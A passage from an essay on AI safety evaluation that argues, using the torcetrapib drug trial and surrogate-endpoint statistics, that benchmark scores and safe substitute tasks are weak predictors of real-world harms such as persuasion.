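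Torcetrapib failed in a similar way. People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, tend to have less heart disease, and the drug raised HDL by about 72 per cent. In a trial of about 15,000 patients that was stopped early, in 2006, 93 people on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the control group. The drug also directly raised blood pressure, which measuring HDL couldn't detect. It was the first drug of its class to reach such a large trial, so results from older drugs were a poor guide to its effects. Past releases may likewise be a poor guide to the effects of a model with new kinds of tools.

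Trial-level scatter also limits what a good surrogate can predict. Suppose each extra point of benchmark score adds 2 incidents per 100,000 conversations, and direct effects have a standard deviation of 5. Even if the developer knows the slope exactly, the predicted effect of a 3-point gain is 6 more incidents per 100,000 conversations, with a 95 per cent range from about −4 to +16. The range excludes zero only if the score rises by at least 4.9 points. Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect, and a developer could calculate it before deciding which changes in score deserve attention.

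### Harms that trials cannot produce

Trials of severe harms have to use safe substitute tasks, so benchmark scores have to predict success on the substitute task, and that success has to predict the real harm.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking a substitute against other safe tasks that resemble it, for example by requiring it to explain more than 25 per cent of the variance in results on those tasks, which means a correlation above 0.5. That is a useful minimum, but two moderate correlations only loosely constrain a third. If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.7 with the substitute, and the substitute has a correlation of 0.5 with the real harm, the benchmark's correlation with the harm could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. It would be 0.35 if the benchmark carried no information about the harm beyond what the substitute provides.

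Similar tasks can also rank models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models, most of which used another AI in place of the person being persuaded. The rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25, and sampling noise was unlikely to explain the differences. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

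Part of the reason was that some models refused the manipulative tasks but accepted the honest ones. A substitute task that seems harmless may therefore overstate how much a model would help with the real task, if the model would refuse the real one. Excluding refusals would be reasonable if the concern is someone who can get around the safeguards, but counting them as failures better describes ordinary use.

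Researchers can test the link between a benchmark and a substitute task with as many models and participants as they can afford. For the most severe harms, estimates of the link between the substitute task and real-world harm will still depend on comparisons with milder tasks and on expert judgement.
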